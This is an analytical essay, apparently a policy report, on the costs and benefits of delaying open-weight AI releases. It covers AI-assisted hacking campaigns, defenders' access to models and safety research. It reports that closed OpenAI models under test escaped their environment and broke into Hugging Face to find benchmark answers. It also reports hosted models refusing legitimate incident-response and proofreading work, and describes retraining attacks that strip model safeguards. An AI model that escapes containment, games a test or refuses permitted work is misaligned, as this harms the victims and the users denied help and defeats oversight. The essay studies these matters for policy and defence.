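None of these cases shows an attacker running downloaded weights. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* raises the possibility that Vapor Panda cut its costs by running models on its own systems, and adds that the group may also have paid for other advanced models. In the bank attacks, a reseller might have been passing requests to DeepSeek or running the published weights itself.

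Other evidence of private use is stronger but less relevant to near-frontier models. The South Korean security company Genians found signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had used and experimented with local language models, which run on the user's own machines. These models were almost certainly open-weight, but they may well have been small, since small models are much easier to run locally.

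Attackers who run models privately are also the hardest to identify. CrowdStrike learned about the bank attacker from files left exposed online, and it recovered transcripts of Vapor Panda's sessions. A more careful group with its own hardware might leave no evidence of which model it used, or that it used one at all. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that private use is rare.

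Even proof that Vapor Panda had downloaded DeepSeek wouldn't show that releasing the weights caused the harm, because the group might have done the same thing another way. According to its documentation, ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The 2025 espionage group ran a similar operation on Claude, as did the four groups that mostly used Claude between May and August 2026. The most damaging AI intrusion also need not involve an outside attacker, since OpenAI's own closed models broke into Hugging Face in July.

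Price may explain why Vapor Panda mostly used DeepSeek. In one intrusion, its planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices AISI used for its simulated network, that would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro or $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.6. If all 200 targets had needed as much, the totals would be about $3,300 and $238,000. These figures are rough because the agents' mix of new and repeated text may have differed from AISI's, and CrowdStrike's public account doesn't identify the version of DeepSeek. A state could afford either sum, but the cheaper model would make it easier to attack organisations of little individual value. DeepSeek could have offered the same low price without publishing its weights, although publication lets other hosts compete with it.

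Those who think the lag buys safety can reply that closed access would have given someone a chance to intervene. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 had about 30 targets. Vapor Panda's campaign reached more than 200, and CrowdStrike, rather than an AI company, exposed it. The comparison gives their view some support, but models and harnesses improved a great deal in the 13 months between the campaigns, and the four groups that misused Claude in 2026 also broke into many organisations. If Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek had the same technical opportunity to stop it that Anthropic would have had.

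Together, the cases are good evidence that cheap, lightly guarded models help attackers work on a larger scale, but weak evidence that this depended on published weights. The argument that the lag buys safety would be much stronger if investigators found a large campaign running on private copies of an open-weight model after closed developers had banned the same group.

### Counts of AI-driven attacks

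A single campaign can be unusual, so totals over time should in principle be a better test, and CrowdStrike has given several. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that Meyers told theCUBE the company had tracked 26 "agentic adversaries" in 30 days. CyberScoop later reported CrowdStrike's monthly counts of attacks. *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told CNBC in December that almost half of the attacks the company had tracked in the previous month involved AI.

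| Period | Figure | What CrowdStrike counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Up 89 per cent on 2024 | Attacks by groups that use AI |
| 30 days, reported in early September 2026 | 26 | Groups that use AI agents |
| September 2026 | About 45 | Attacks by such groups |
| October 2026, to about the 29th | 126 | Attacks by such groups |
| The month before 2 December 2026 | Almost half | Share of tracked attacks that involved AI |

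Only the September and October figures measure the same thing, and they show attacks nearly tripling in a month. The other rows give a number of groups, a percentage increase and a share of all attacks. An attack might count as AI-assisted if the attacker only used a chatbot to write one email, so the final row doesn't mean that agents carried out half of the attacks.

It is also unclear what CrowdStrike counts as one attack. Its looser estimate is that Vapor Panda alone compromised about 140 organisations in October, more than the 126 attacks the company reported for all groups together. CrowdStrike must be counting something other than victims, perhaps separate operations or the attacks it saw directly.

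Better detection probably explains part of the rise. ARTEX leaves its own name in files and accounts, and its trial and error generates hundreds of log entries. CrowdStrike has published a list of these traces, so security teams will find attacks in October that they might have missed in September. But attackers who change the names, or use software that leaves fewer traces, may escape notice. The count could therefore overstate the growth in AI-driven attacks and understate their number.

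The spread of ARTEX itself may also explain the October surge. Google's researchers had seen several groups, including extortion gangs, using it since late August. Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide* reports that Japanese investigators found it on six overseas servers being used to target about 80 businesses. DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had all come out by the end of July. The surge fits the arrival of a convenient harness at least as well as that of any one model, though the harness would have been less useful without cheap models to run in it.

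ARTEX also shows how hard it is to withdraw something once it is published. Its author, who uses the name Autumn-27, condemned the misuse on 8 October, ended public updates and later withdrew the code. But copies still circulate, including a commercial edition, and Kurtz said attackers were using 12,000 versions. Model weights would be hard to withdraw for the same reason, but ARTEX is ordinary software, and a lag between closed and open models would not have delayed it.

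A campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America shows where a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, saves attackers time. The intruders broke in by hand through a database server, spent about a day looking around and then waited two weeks. After they installed CyberStrikeAI, the agent secured their access within two minutes and spent about five hours mapping the network. They controlled administrator accounts three to four days after starting the agent. Help Net Security reports these findings by the security company Kaspersky but does not identify the AI model the agent used.

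Even a perfect count of AI-driven attacks would not measure the harm AI caused. If there were 100 attacks a month both before and after attackers adopted AI, and half now used it, the count of AI-driven attacks would have risen from zero to 50 a month with no additional attacks overall. TeamT5's claim that attacks more than doubled would be more useful if the increase could be tied to a model. Outsiders have not verified Kurtz's figures, and he has a commercial reason to stress the threat. CrowdStrike's shares had risen 22 per cent in the week before the report of his interview.

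The view that attackers are working faster without using new methods has some independent support. The security company Mandiant said attackers still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems. Rohit Nambiar, one of the Google researchers who studied ARTEX, called the activity they had seen a "warning shot" from unsophisticated attackers and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human direction. He also said the threat from AI-powered tools was real.

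### Sexual abuse imagery

The link between open weights and harm is clearest for sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, described the evidence in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity he cited that works to remove child abuse imagery, has found that offenders favour open models for making it. They can run these models offline on their own devices, where nobody can moderate what they produce or detect a crime. Casper thinks this is one of the first areas in which AI is causing widespread and devastating harm.

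Here offenders choose open models because they can use them without outside control, which a closed service cannot offer. That makes the counterfactual much clearer than for Vapor Panda. If open models didn't exist, some offenders would misuse closed image services, but they would have to get past filters and risk having an account linked to the crime. Kapoor and colleagues had already found in 2024 that this use of open models posed considerable marginal risk.

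The finding is less useful for judging whether a few months' lag is valuable. Offenders need an image model that makes convincing pictures on hardware they own, and it doesn't have to be near the frontier. Delaying the first such models by six months would have spared some victims for that time. It would have prevented harm permanently only if developers had used the delay to make the models less suitable for abuse, for example by removing sexual material from the training data. Delaying today's new models would do little about the copies that offenders already have.

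Casper also reported that a search of Hugging Face returned about 7,000 models labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", which means that somebody has removed the model's refusals. Like ThreatDown's later count, this figure measures the supply of such models, not how many attackers use them. He said that the best techniques for making trained-in safeguards resist tampering usually fail after a few dozen, or at most a couple of hundred, steps of further training. Removing dangerous material from the data before training works better. In one experiment on biological knowledge, it made a model about ten times as resistant to tampering as earlier methods had.

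### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

No public evidence links an open-weight model to an attack that killed large numbers of people, and sceptics are right that some warnings about earlier releases have not come true. But a rare event can fail to occur for a long time by chance, so two years without such an attack is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

Suppose that such attacks happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is

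P(none) = e^(−λT)

DeepSeek published R1 about 1.9 years before December 2026. If the true rate were one attack a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be 15 per cent. At about 1.6 attacks a year, the chance would be 5 per cent, a common threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. The record is therefore evidence against the expectation that open models would cause catastrophes every few months, but it cannot rule out one every two or three years.

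The absence of an attack since R1's release barely helps in choosing between more moderate estimates of the risk. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no attack over that period is about 98 per cent, and if it is 0.01 per cent, the chance is above 99.9 per cent. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely before the release should now favour the lower one by only about 1.02 to 1. Yet if an attack would kill a million people, the two estimates differ by 9,900 expected deaths a year.

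The relevant period is also shorter than 1.9 years, because R1 was much weaker than the open models of 2026. Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights only about four months ago, and a biological attack could take longer than that to prepare. A plot that failed, or that police stopped early, might leave no public sign that a model had helped.

Anthropic judged that its closed Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. If no open model has reached that level, the period without an attack since R1 came before the release that believers in the lag fear most. If one has, that period is more relevant but still very short. Laboratory trials with current open models, and records of foiled plots in which someone used one, would be better evidence about the risk than another year without an attack.

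## Whether a delay slows defenders as much as attackers

Security teams use AI models to find flaws, read attack logs and write patches, so keeping a model from attackers can also keep it from defenders. In the formula for the value of a lag, C is the number of attacks that succeed because defenders lack the model, and G is the number prevented by defences built during the lag. Sceptics think C is large, and their best evidence is an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026.

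### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), AI agents attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July without human direction, and investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. The agents uploaded malicious datasets, which made the platform's automatic processing software reveal its credentials and later run the agents' commands. One stolen credential then gave them control of several clusters of machines at once, because a configuration error had given its account far too many permissions.

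Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of the attack with more than 17,000 events, too many to read by hand. The security team wanted AI models to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried frontier models through their developers' services. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

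The team then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. The agents had disguised their traffic by cutting it into chunks, scrambling it with a key and compressing it, and noze reports that GLM-5.2 undid this. Once the team had replicated the key, it recovered four times as many secrets as a simple search of the logs had found. The extra secrets matter because a company has to replace every stolen credential, and one that it misses can let the intruder back in.

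Running the model in-house also kept the log, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that using one's own machines also avoids the risk that a provider will mistake a responder for an attacker and flag the customer's account during an emergency.

Security researchers had already complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models blocked defensive questions, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. The intrusion at Hugging Face gave them a concrete example of the problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, considered it the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. He added that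 Claude Fable 5 had refused even to proofread his article about the intrusion. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that an American ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that refused.

On 27 July, 37 companies, including Hugging Face, Nvidia and CrowdStrike, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the alliance used the case to argue for defences built on open models and tools that any defender can study and adapt, though it said defenders need both open and closed models. It also accepted that open models lack safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and called for rigorous evaluation and clear rules against misuse.

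### How much the open weights mattered

The attackers were two of OpenAI's closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, without the safeguards it applies to its products. They escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers. Delaying open-weight models could not have prevented this, since the research model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

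OpenAI says the safeguards on its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, the case supports both safeguards on closed models and access to open models for responders. But OpenAI is judging its own defences, and it did not link its models to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

The case also weakens the claim that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'. GLM-5.2 was well behind the models it helped to investigate. Its predecessor, GLM-5.1, had built far fewer exploits on ExploitGym than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI described the research model as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Being some months behind the frontier did little harm because reading a log is easier than planning a break-in. Hugging Face needed a competent model that it could run immediately and that would examine malicious code.

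A new delay might have slowed defenders more. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about a month before the intrusion. If a rule had delayed open-weight releases by two months, Hugging Face would have had to use DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April, or something older. V4-Pro might have been able to decode the traffic, but it is unclear whether it could have done so as quickly.

Much of the damage had causes that no model would have removed. Several security systems raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them or prioritised them enough. Ordinary configuration mistakes also accounted for much of the agents' success. A language model that sorted Hugging Face's alerts did help to detect the intrusion, but the company didn't identify that model as GLM-5.2 in its disclosure.

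The public record shows refusals only from one developer's models, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The security newsletter tl;dr sec pointed out that Hugging Face's technical report did not mention trying OpenAI's models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a suitable model ready before an incident. Delangue went further and called open source the fastest way to equip every defender. His business depends on open models, but the company's narrower advice to have a model ready is sound regardless.

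Trusted access, in which a developer gives vetted users a less restricted model, could prevent many such refusals. Anthropic had such a scheme seven weeks before the attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says the company's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without certain safeguards. Its examples of such use are vulnerability research, penetration testing and red-teaming (attacking a system with permission in order to test it). The list does not include incident response, but it is not meant to be complete.

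Even a generous scheme would leave two of Hugging Face's problems unsolved. A company would have to join before it was attacked, and it would still have to send its logs to somebody else. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate reasons for using open models. A hospital whose logs contain patient records may be unable to use a hosted model, even one that never refuses.

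### Who gets the restricted models

Anthropic shares Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. The project then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Plushcap's summary of a later announcement. Other defenders got weaker models with better tools. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan a company's code and suggest patches. It also offers qualifying security teams the harness and instructions it developed with Glasswing's partners.

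The American government has also decided who may use these models. After the June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse them, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised the letter and said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". The government later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved organisations, and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview at first. Defenders can hardly base their emergency plans on models if a government may suddenly end their access.

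About 200 organisations is a small share of those at risk. The announcement of the expansion, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, refers to "millions of organizations and developers" who are vulnerable to cyberattacks. If there were only one million, Glasswing would include one in 5,000. That understates its reach, because a partner's repairs protect everyone who uses its software. But the groups outside it gain different things from the window and lack different things:

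| Group | What they can gain during the window | What many still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | Patches from their suppliers; scans with public models | Security staff, and money for large scans |
| Hospitals and utilities | Patches; places in Glasswing for a few | Staff to test and install the patches |
| Open-source maintainers | Reports of flaws, sometimes with a suggested fix | Time to check the reports and repair the code |
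| Organisations outside the United States | Patches; places for some in more than 15 countries | Assurance that American access will continue |

Most small firms probably have bigger weaknesses than their lack of access to Mythos. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* cites Verizon's finding that at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Only about a quarter of those attacks exploited a software vulnerability. A better tool for finding flaws would not directly prevent the other three-quarters, and when an attack does exploit a flaw, it will often be in software that another company wrote.

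Phil Venables, formerly head of security at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies without Mythos could scan their code with cheaper models and still find plenty of flaws. His advice lowers C, because it implies that most firms lose little by waiting for the best model. It also lowers G, since defenders without privileged access could have found some of the flaws uncovered through Glasswing.

### What Glasswing has found and fixed

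The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Anthropic reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Mozilla figure is the most useful because it counts repairs, whereas Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been fixed.

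Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes a running count of the results. The table shows its May figures and the count that Anthropic (2026) gave on 2 November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records some of the May figures. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
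|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month between the two dates, while Anthropic reported about 650. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog roughly tripled. At the same pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

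The real situation is probably somewhat better than that. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and they presumably fix the most dangerous ones first. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of the backlog may be false alarms. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 other candidates and judged 94.2 per cent valid, but they counted a flaw as valid even if its maintainer was unlikely to fix it.

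People are now the bottleneck at almost every stage. The firms that review candidate vulnerabilities cannot keep up with the models that find them, and several maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, while maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 most serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May.

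*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports problems in Anthropic's data. Garrity wrote it for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. Nearly five months into Glasswing, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of one set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

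The security writer Bruce Schneier was harsher, complaining in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they could not check. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But withholding them makes the gains from the window hardest for outsiders to verify while the window is open.

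A patch also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks on average to fix, presumably counting only those that maintainers have fixed. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, to give users time to update. A flaw on this schedule becomes public about two months after it is reported, which is within a cyber lag of four to seven months, but a flaw that waits a year for a maintainer's attention is still unpatched when the lag ends. Anthropic has no count of installations and warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

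### When broad access favours defenders

The July industry letter, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes the general case for wide access. More than 270 organisations had signed it by early August, many with a commercial interest in open models. The letter argues that because attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats. It also argues that open models would let many teams look for and repair flaws. It admits that open weights carry real risks, and that modified copies are hard to trace once a developer has published the weights.

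Amodei did not sign it, and in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) he thought broad access "at least as likely" to help attackers more than defenders. His worked example is biology, so it doesn't settle the question for software.

Defenders may need strong models even if giving those models to everyone would help attackers more than defenders. The disagreement is about whether developers can give defenders access without also giving it to attackers, and whether they would reach enough defenders if they tried.

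A calculation shows how much depends on who gets the model first. Suppose defenders need D days to find a flaw, repair it and install the patch, attackers need A days to find and exploit the same flaw, and the lag lasts L days. If defenders have the closed model throughout the lag and attackers have to wait for the open one, attackers can exploit the flaw for

E = D − L − A

days, or not at all if the result is negative. Let D be 89 days, made up of 30 for finding and checking the flaw, 14 for the patch and 45 for installation. Let A be 10 and L be 150. The 14 and 45 days come from Anthropic's account, and the other values are invented.

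| Who has the model during the lag | Days defenders need | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, because there is no lag | 89 | 79 |
| Defenders only | 89 | 0 |
| Defenders only, but the flaw waits a year for repair | 454 | 294 |
| Neither side | 89 | 79, starting after release |
| Attackers only | 89 | 229 |

Amodei's position fits the first row. If a developer publishes a powerful model on day one, attackers can use it long before everyone has installed a patch. A lag removes that exposure for defenders who have the closed model and can patch promptly. For defenders with neither access to the model nor a supplier working on their behalf, the lag only postpones the same 79 days of exposure.

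The letter's position is strongest in the last row, where attackers already have the capability and defenders don't, so each extra day of lag adds a day of exposure. That imbalance can arise with closed models on general sale. The hacking groups that CrowdStrike studied got Claude to help them break into hospitals and government bodies, while Claude's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's responders. There is much less reason to think it arose with the restricted Mythos Preview.

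The value of having more people search for flaws also depends on how quickly the flaws are repaired. The letter assumes that wider access leads to more repairs. That is plausible for companies that own their code, such as Claude Security's customers, and for online services that can patch their own servers at once. But volunteer maintainers already receive reports faster than they can handle them. If thousands more people scanned the same projects, they would send many duplicate or mistaken reports, and the attackers among them would not report what they found. Amodei's warning is more convincing for volunteer-maintained software, at least until maintainers have more help.

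Finally, defenders have to be able to use the model. A closed model is of little use if it refuses a responder's requests or if the responder's clients forbid sending their data elsewhere, while an open model requires hardware and staff that some firms lack. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a smaller company could have done the same analysis with a small open model. That is a fair question, because Hugging Face had the machines and expertise to run a large model during an emergency, and many of the organisations left out of Glasswing do not have both.

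### The gains and costs of the window

G is above zero for cyber security, but the number of flaws found greatly overstates it. A repair adds to G only if users install it in time, an attacker would otherwise have used the flaw, and defenders would not have fixed it without the window. The attacks by Storm-0940 and the four groups CrowdStrike described relied on known weaknesses and stolen credentials, so repairs to newly found flaws would have stopped few of them. Such repairs matter more against future attackers who use open models to find and exploit new flaws cheaply.

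Longer delays would increase G slowly where repair is the bottleneck. Garrity's count of 421 patches is consistent with a fairly steady rate of about 100 a month. At that rate, another month of delay would let maintainers fix about 2 per cent of the November backlog. Companies that repair their own code quickly would gain more, but they also have less need for a long delay.

The Hugging Face case gives little reason to think that C is large under the existing lag. The company had an open model good enough for the job and lacked only a hosted model that would do it. The case does not show an attack succeeding because the defender lacked a newer open model, so it does not support the value of 5 that both the believer and the sceptic gave C in the earlier illustration.

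It is better evidence about an imposed delay or a ban. A long delay would have deprived the responders of GLM-5.2 without making Opus or Fable any less likely to refuse. An older open model would become a worse substitute as attackers' tools improved. C would therefore grow with the length of the delay, and fastest for organisations that have no trusted access or cannot send their data to a provider.

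Governments and developers could limit the harm a delay does to defenders by enrolling incident responders in trusted access before they need it, and by letting some of them run capable models on their own machines during the delay. The second measure would risk a leak of the weights. Paying for more people to check reports and repair open-source code would raise G without withholding a model from anyone.

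## Whether a delay slows safety research

In the formula for the value of a lag, C also includes attacks that succeed because safety researchers had no open model to study. Casper said it is hard to overstate how much good open models do by spreading power and enabling safety research. Sceptics infer that delaying open releases would slow safety research. Whether it would depends on which models the research needs and how new they have to be.

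### Research that needs the weights

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a closed model and record the answers. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined 258 papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models, and sorted the uses into eight kinds. Five, such as compressing a model or combining it with another, were possible only with the weights. Two more, retraining a model and examining its internals, mostly required them. Prompting was the only kind that didn't, and it was almost the only use in the papers on closed models. The sample covers all kinds of research up to 2024, so it shows what weights make possible but not how much safety research depends on them.

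Safety researchers use weights to see what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. Activations can show how a model recognises a harmful request, while prompting the model shows only whether it refuses. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examines how safety is related to the language of a text in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into simpler features, and needed a separate one for each layer: 32 for Llama 3.1, 28 for Qwen 2.5 and 42 for Gemma 2. They could not have done this through a service that returns only finished text, because it would not give them the activations. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compares activations across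 23 open models at different stages of training. It concludes that safety generalises when a model's internal representations are aligned.

Researchers can also alter a model's activations as it runs, to test whether knowledge it seems to lack is merely suppressed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on models they had trained to know little about dangerous biology. They searched for changes at five layers that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then tested the same changes on other questions. The attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to assess each answer separately. The researchers suspected that the changes had given the models tricks for choosing between options, rather than uncovering hidden knowledge.

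Retraining a model shows whether an attacker who had its weights could remove its safeguards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways. Most of the attacks retrained the model, some with harmful examples and some with harmless ones, as an honest company might. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most helpful with harmful requests without lowering its score on a test of general knowledge by more than 10 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests, all 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on each.

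Weights also let one team repeat another's experiment. Miller and colleagues point out that when a developer withdraws a closed model, nobody can replicate the findings that relied on it. Hossain and colleagues could check other researchers' claims because the weights were still available. Five of the 21 models they tested were versions of Llama 3 8B that others had published with added defences, and all five defences failed. Meta had released the original Llama 3 almost two years earlier.

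### How long safeguards survive

Defences against retraining often do worse when outsiders test them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside teams defeat the best methods within several hundred training steps. Each step adjusts the weights once and can use many examples, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Casper's own limit is lower, at a couple of hundred steps at best.

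Those methods are meant to suppress knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning it by filtering the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. They had a language model list suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on dangerous biology. They kept every pretraining document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was more than nine in ten. In the strictest version, they removed all the others. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase of training and restored those it classed as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

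The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. They then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about dangerous biology, over roughly 10,000 steps. They measured the models' knowledge with questions on topics related to biological weapons. A model could score 46 per cent on the original questions by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone.

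The filtered models showed substantial resistance for the full 10,000 steps, the tenfold improvement that Casper described, with no loss of other abilities. They also withstood retraining on harmless Wikipedia text. The same retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best earlier methods, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous material.

This is a good result, but the 10,000-step figure comes from the inventors' own tests, and outside teams have usually lowered such figures. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so others can try to do the same here. The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics cards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which O'Brien and Casper helped write, acknowledges that even thousands of steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text might be harder, but the review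 says it is unclear how much that would hold attackers back.

Filtering also didn't stop models from answering dangerous questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage, as it might after a web search. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

It is also unclear how well filtering training data works outside biology. According to the review, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for tendencies such as toxicity, and OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering out hacking knowledge may be even harder, because attack and defence rely on much of the same knowledge. Moonshot made an early commercial attempt by removing cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

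Much of this research uses open models to make open release safer, so counting all of it as a benefit of open release would be partly circular. If nobody published weights, there would be less need for safeguards that survive retraining. But developers do publish weights, and no single country can stop developers elsewhere, so the research is still valuable. It also gives developers a reason to delay release, because they should test whether a model's safeguards survive retraining before they publish its weights. The review identified only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

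### Which models safety researchers use

Greenblatt (2025) gave unusual weight to research in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He guessed that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. He still thought that publishing them would probably do more good than harm, because it would help outside researchers reduce the risk of an AI takeover and would make the public more aware of what AI can do. He was too unsure to campaign for such releases.

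One commenter on the post thought that Greenblatt had overestimated how much large models help. The commenter's impression was that safety researchers had barely used the full-size DeepSeek R1 and V3, and had worked instead with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and with the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. A reply said that people did use the 70-billion-parameter Llama and would probably move on to larger models.

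Recent studies mostly fit the commenter's impression, at least where the research needs weights. *AgenticEval* (2025) did test a full-size DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters. But it ran the same tests on closed models, so the tests cannot have required weights, and DeepSeek's paid service would have been enough.

| Study | Date | Size of open models, in billions of parameters | Did the method need weights? |
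|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | August 2025 | 6.9 | Yes; the researchers trained their own |
| *AgenticEval* | September 2025 | 8 to 671 | No |
| Hossain and colleagues | February 2026 | Up to 8, with some tests at 32 and 70 | Yes |
| *When Safety Speaks a Language* | August 2026 | 7 to 9 | Yes |
| *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* | September 2026 | 0.6 to 235 | Yes |

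Five studies are a small sample, but broader figures point the same way. Most of the open models in Miller and colleagues' sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those under 10 billion parameters accounted for roughly three-quarters of downloads. However, automated systems inflate the count for small models, and the share of downloads by safety researchers is unknown.

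Cost is the obvious explanation. Hossain and colleagues' main experiment paired 21 models with nine attacks and 40 settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. Few university groups could do that with a model as large as R1, which needs at least nine H100 chips just to hold its 671 billion parameters at one byte each. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that an open model can still be out of reach for many researchers because of the computing power it requires. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert makes a similar case for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Lambert works at Ai2, which developed Olmo 3 and also publishes its training data and code, but his argument agrees with what researchers use.

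The models are often old as well as small. The three in *When Safety Speaks a Language* came out between June and September 2024, about two years before the study. If their developers had held them back for six months, the researchers would still have had them in good time.

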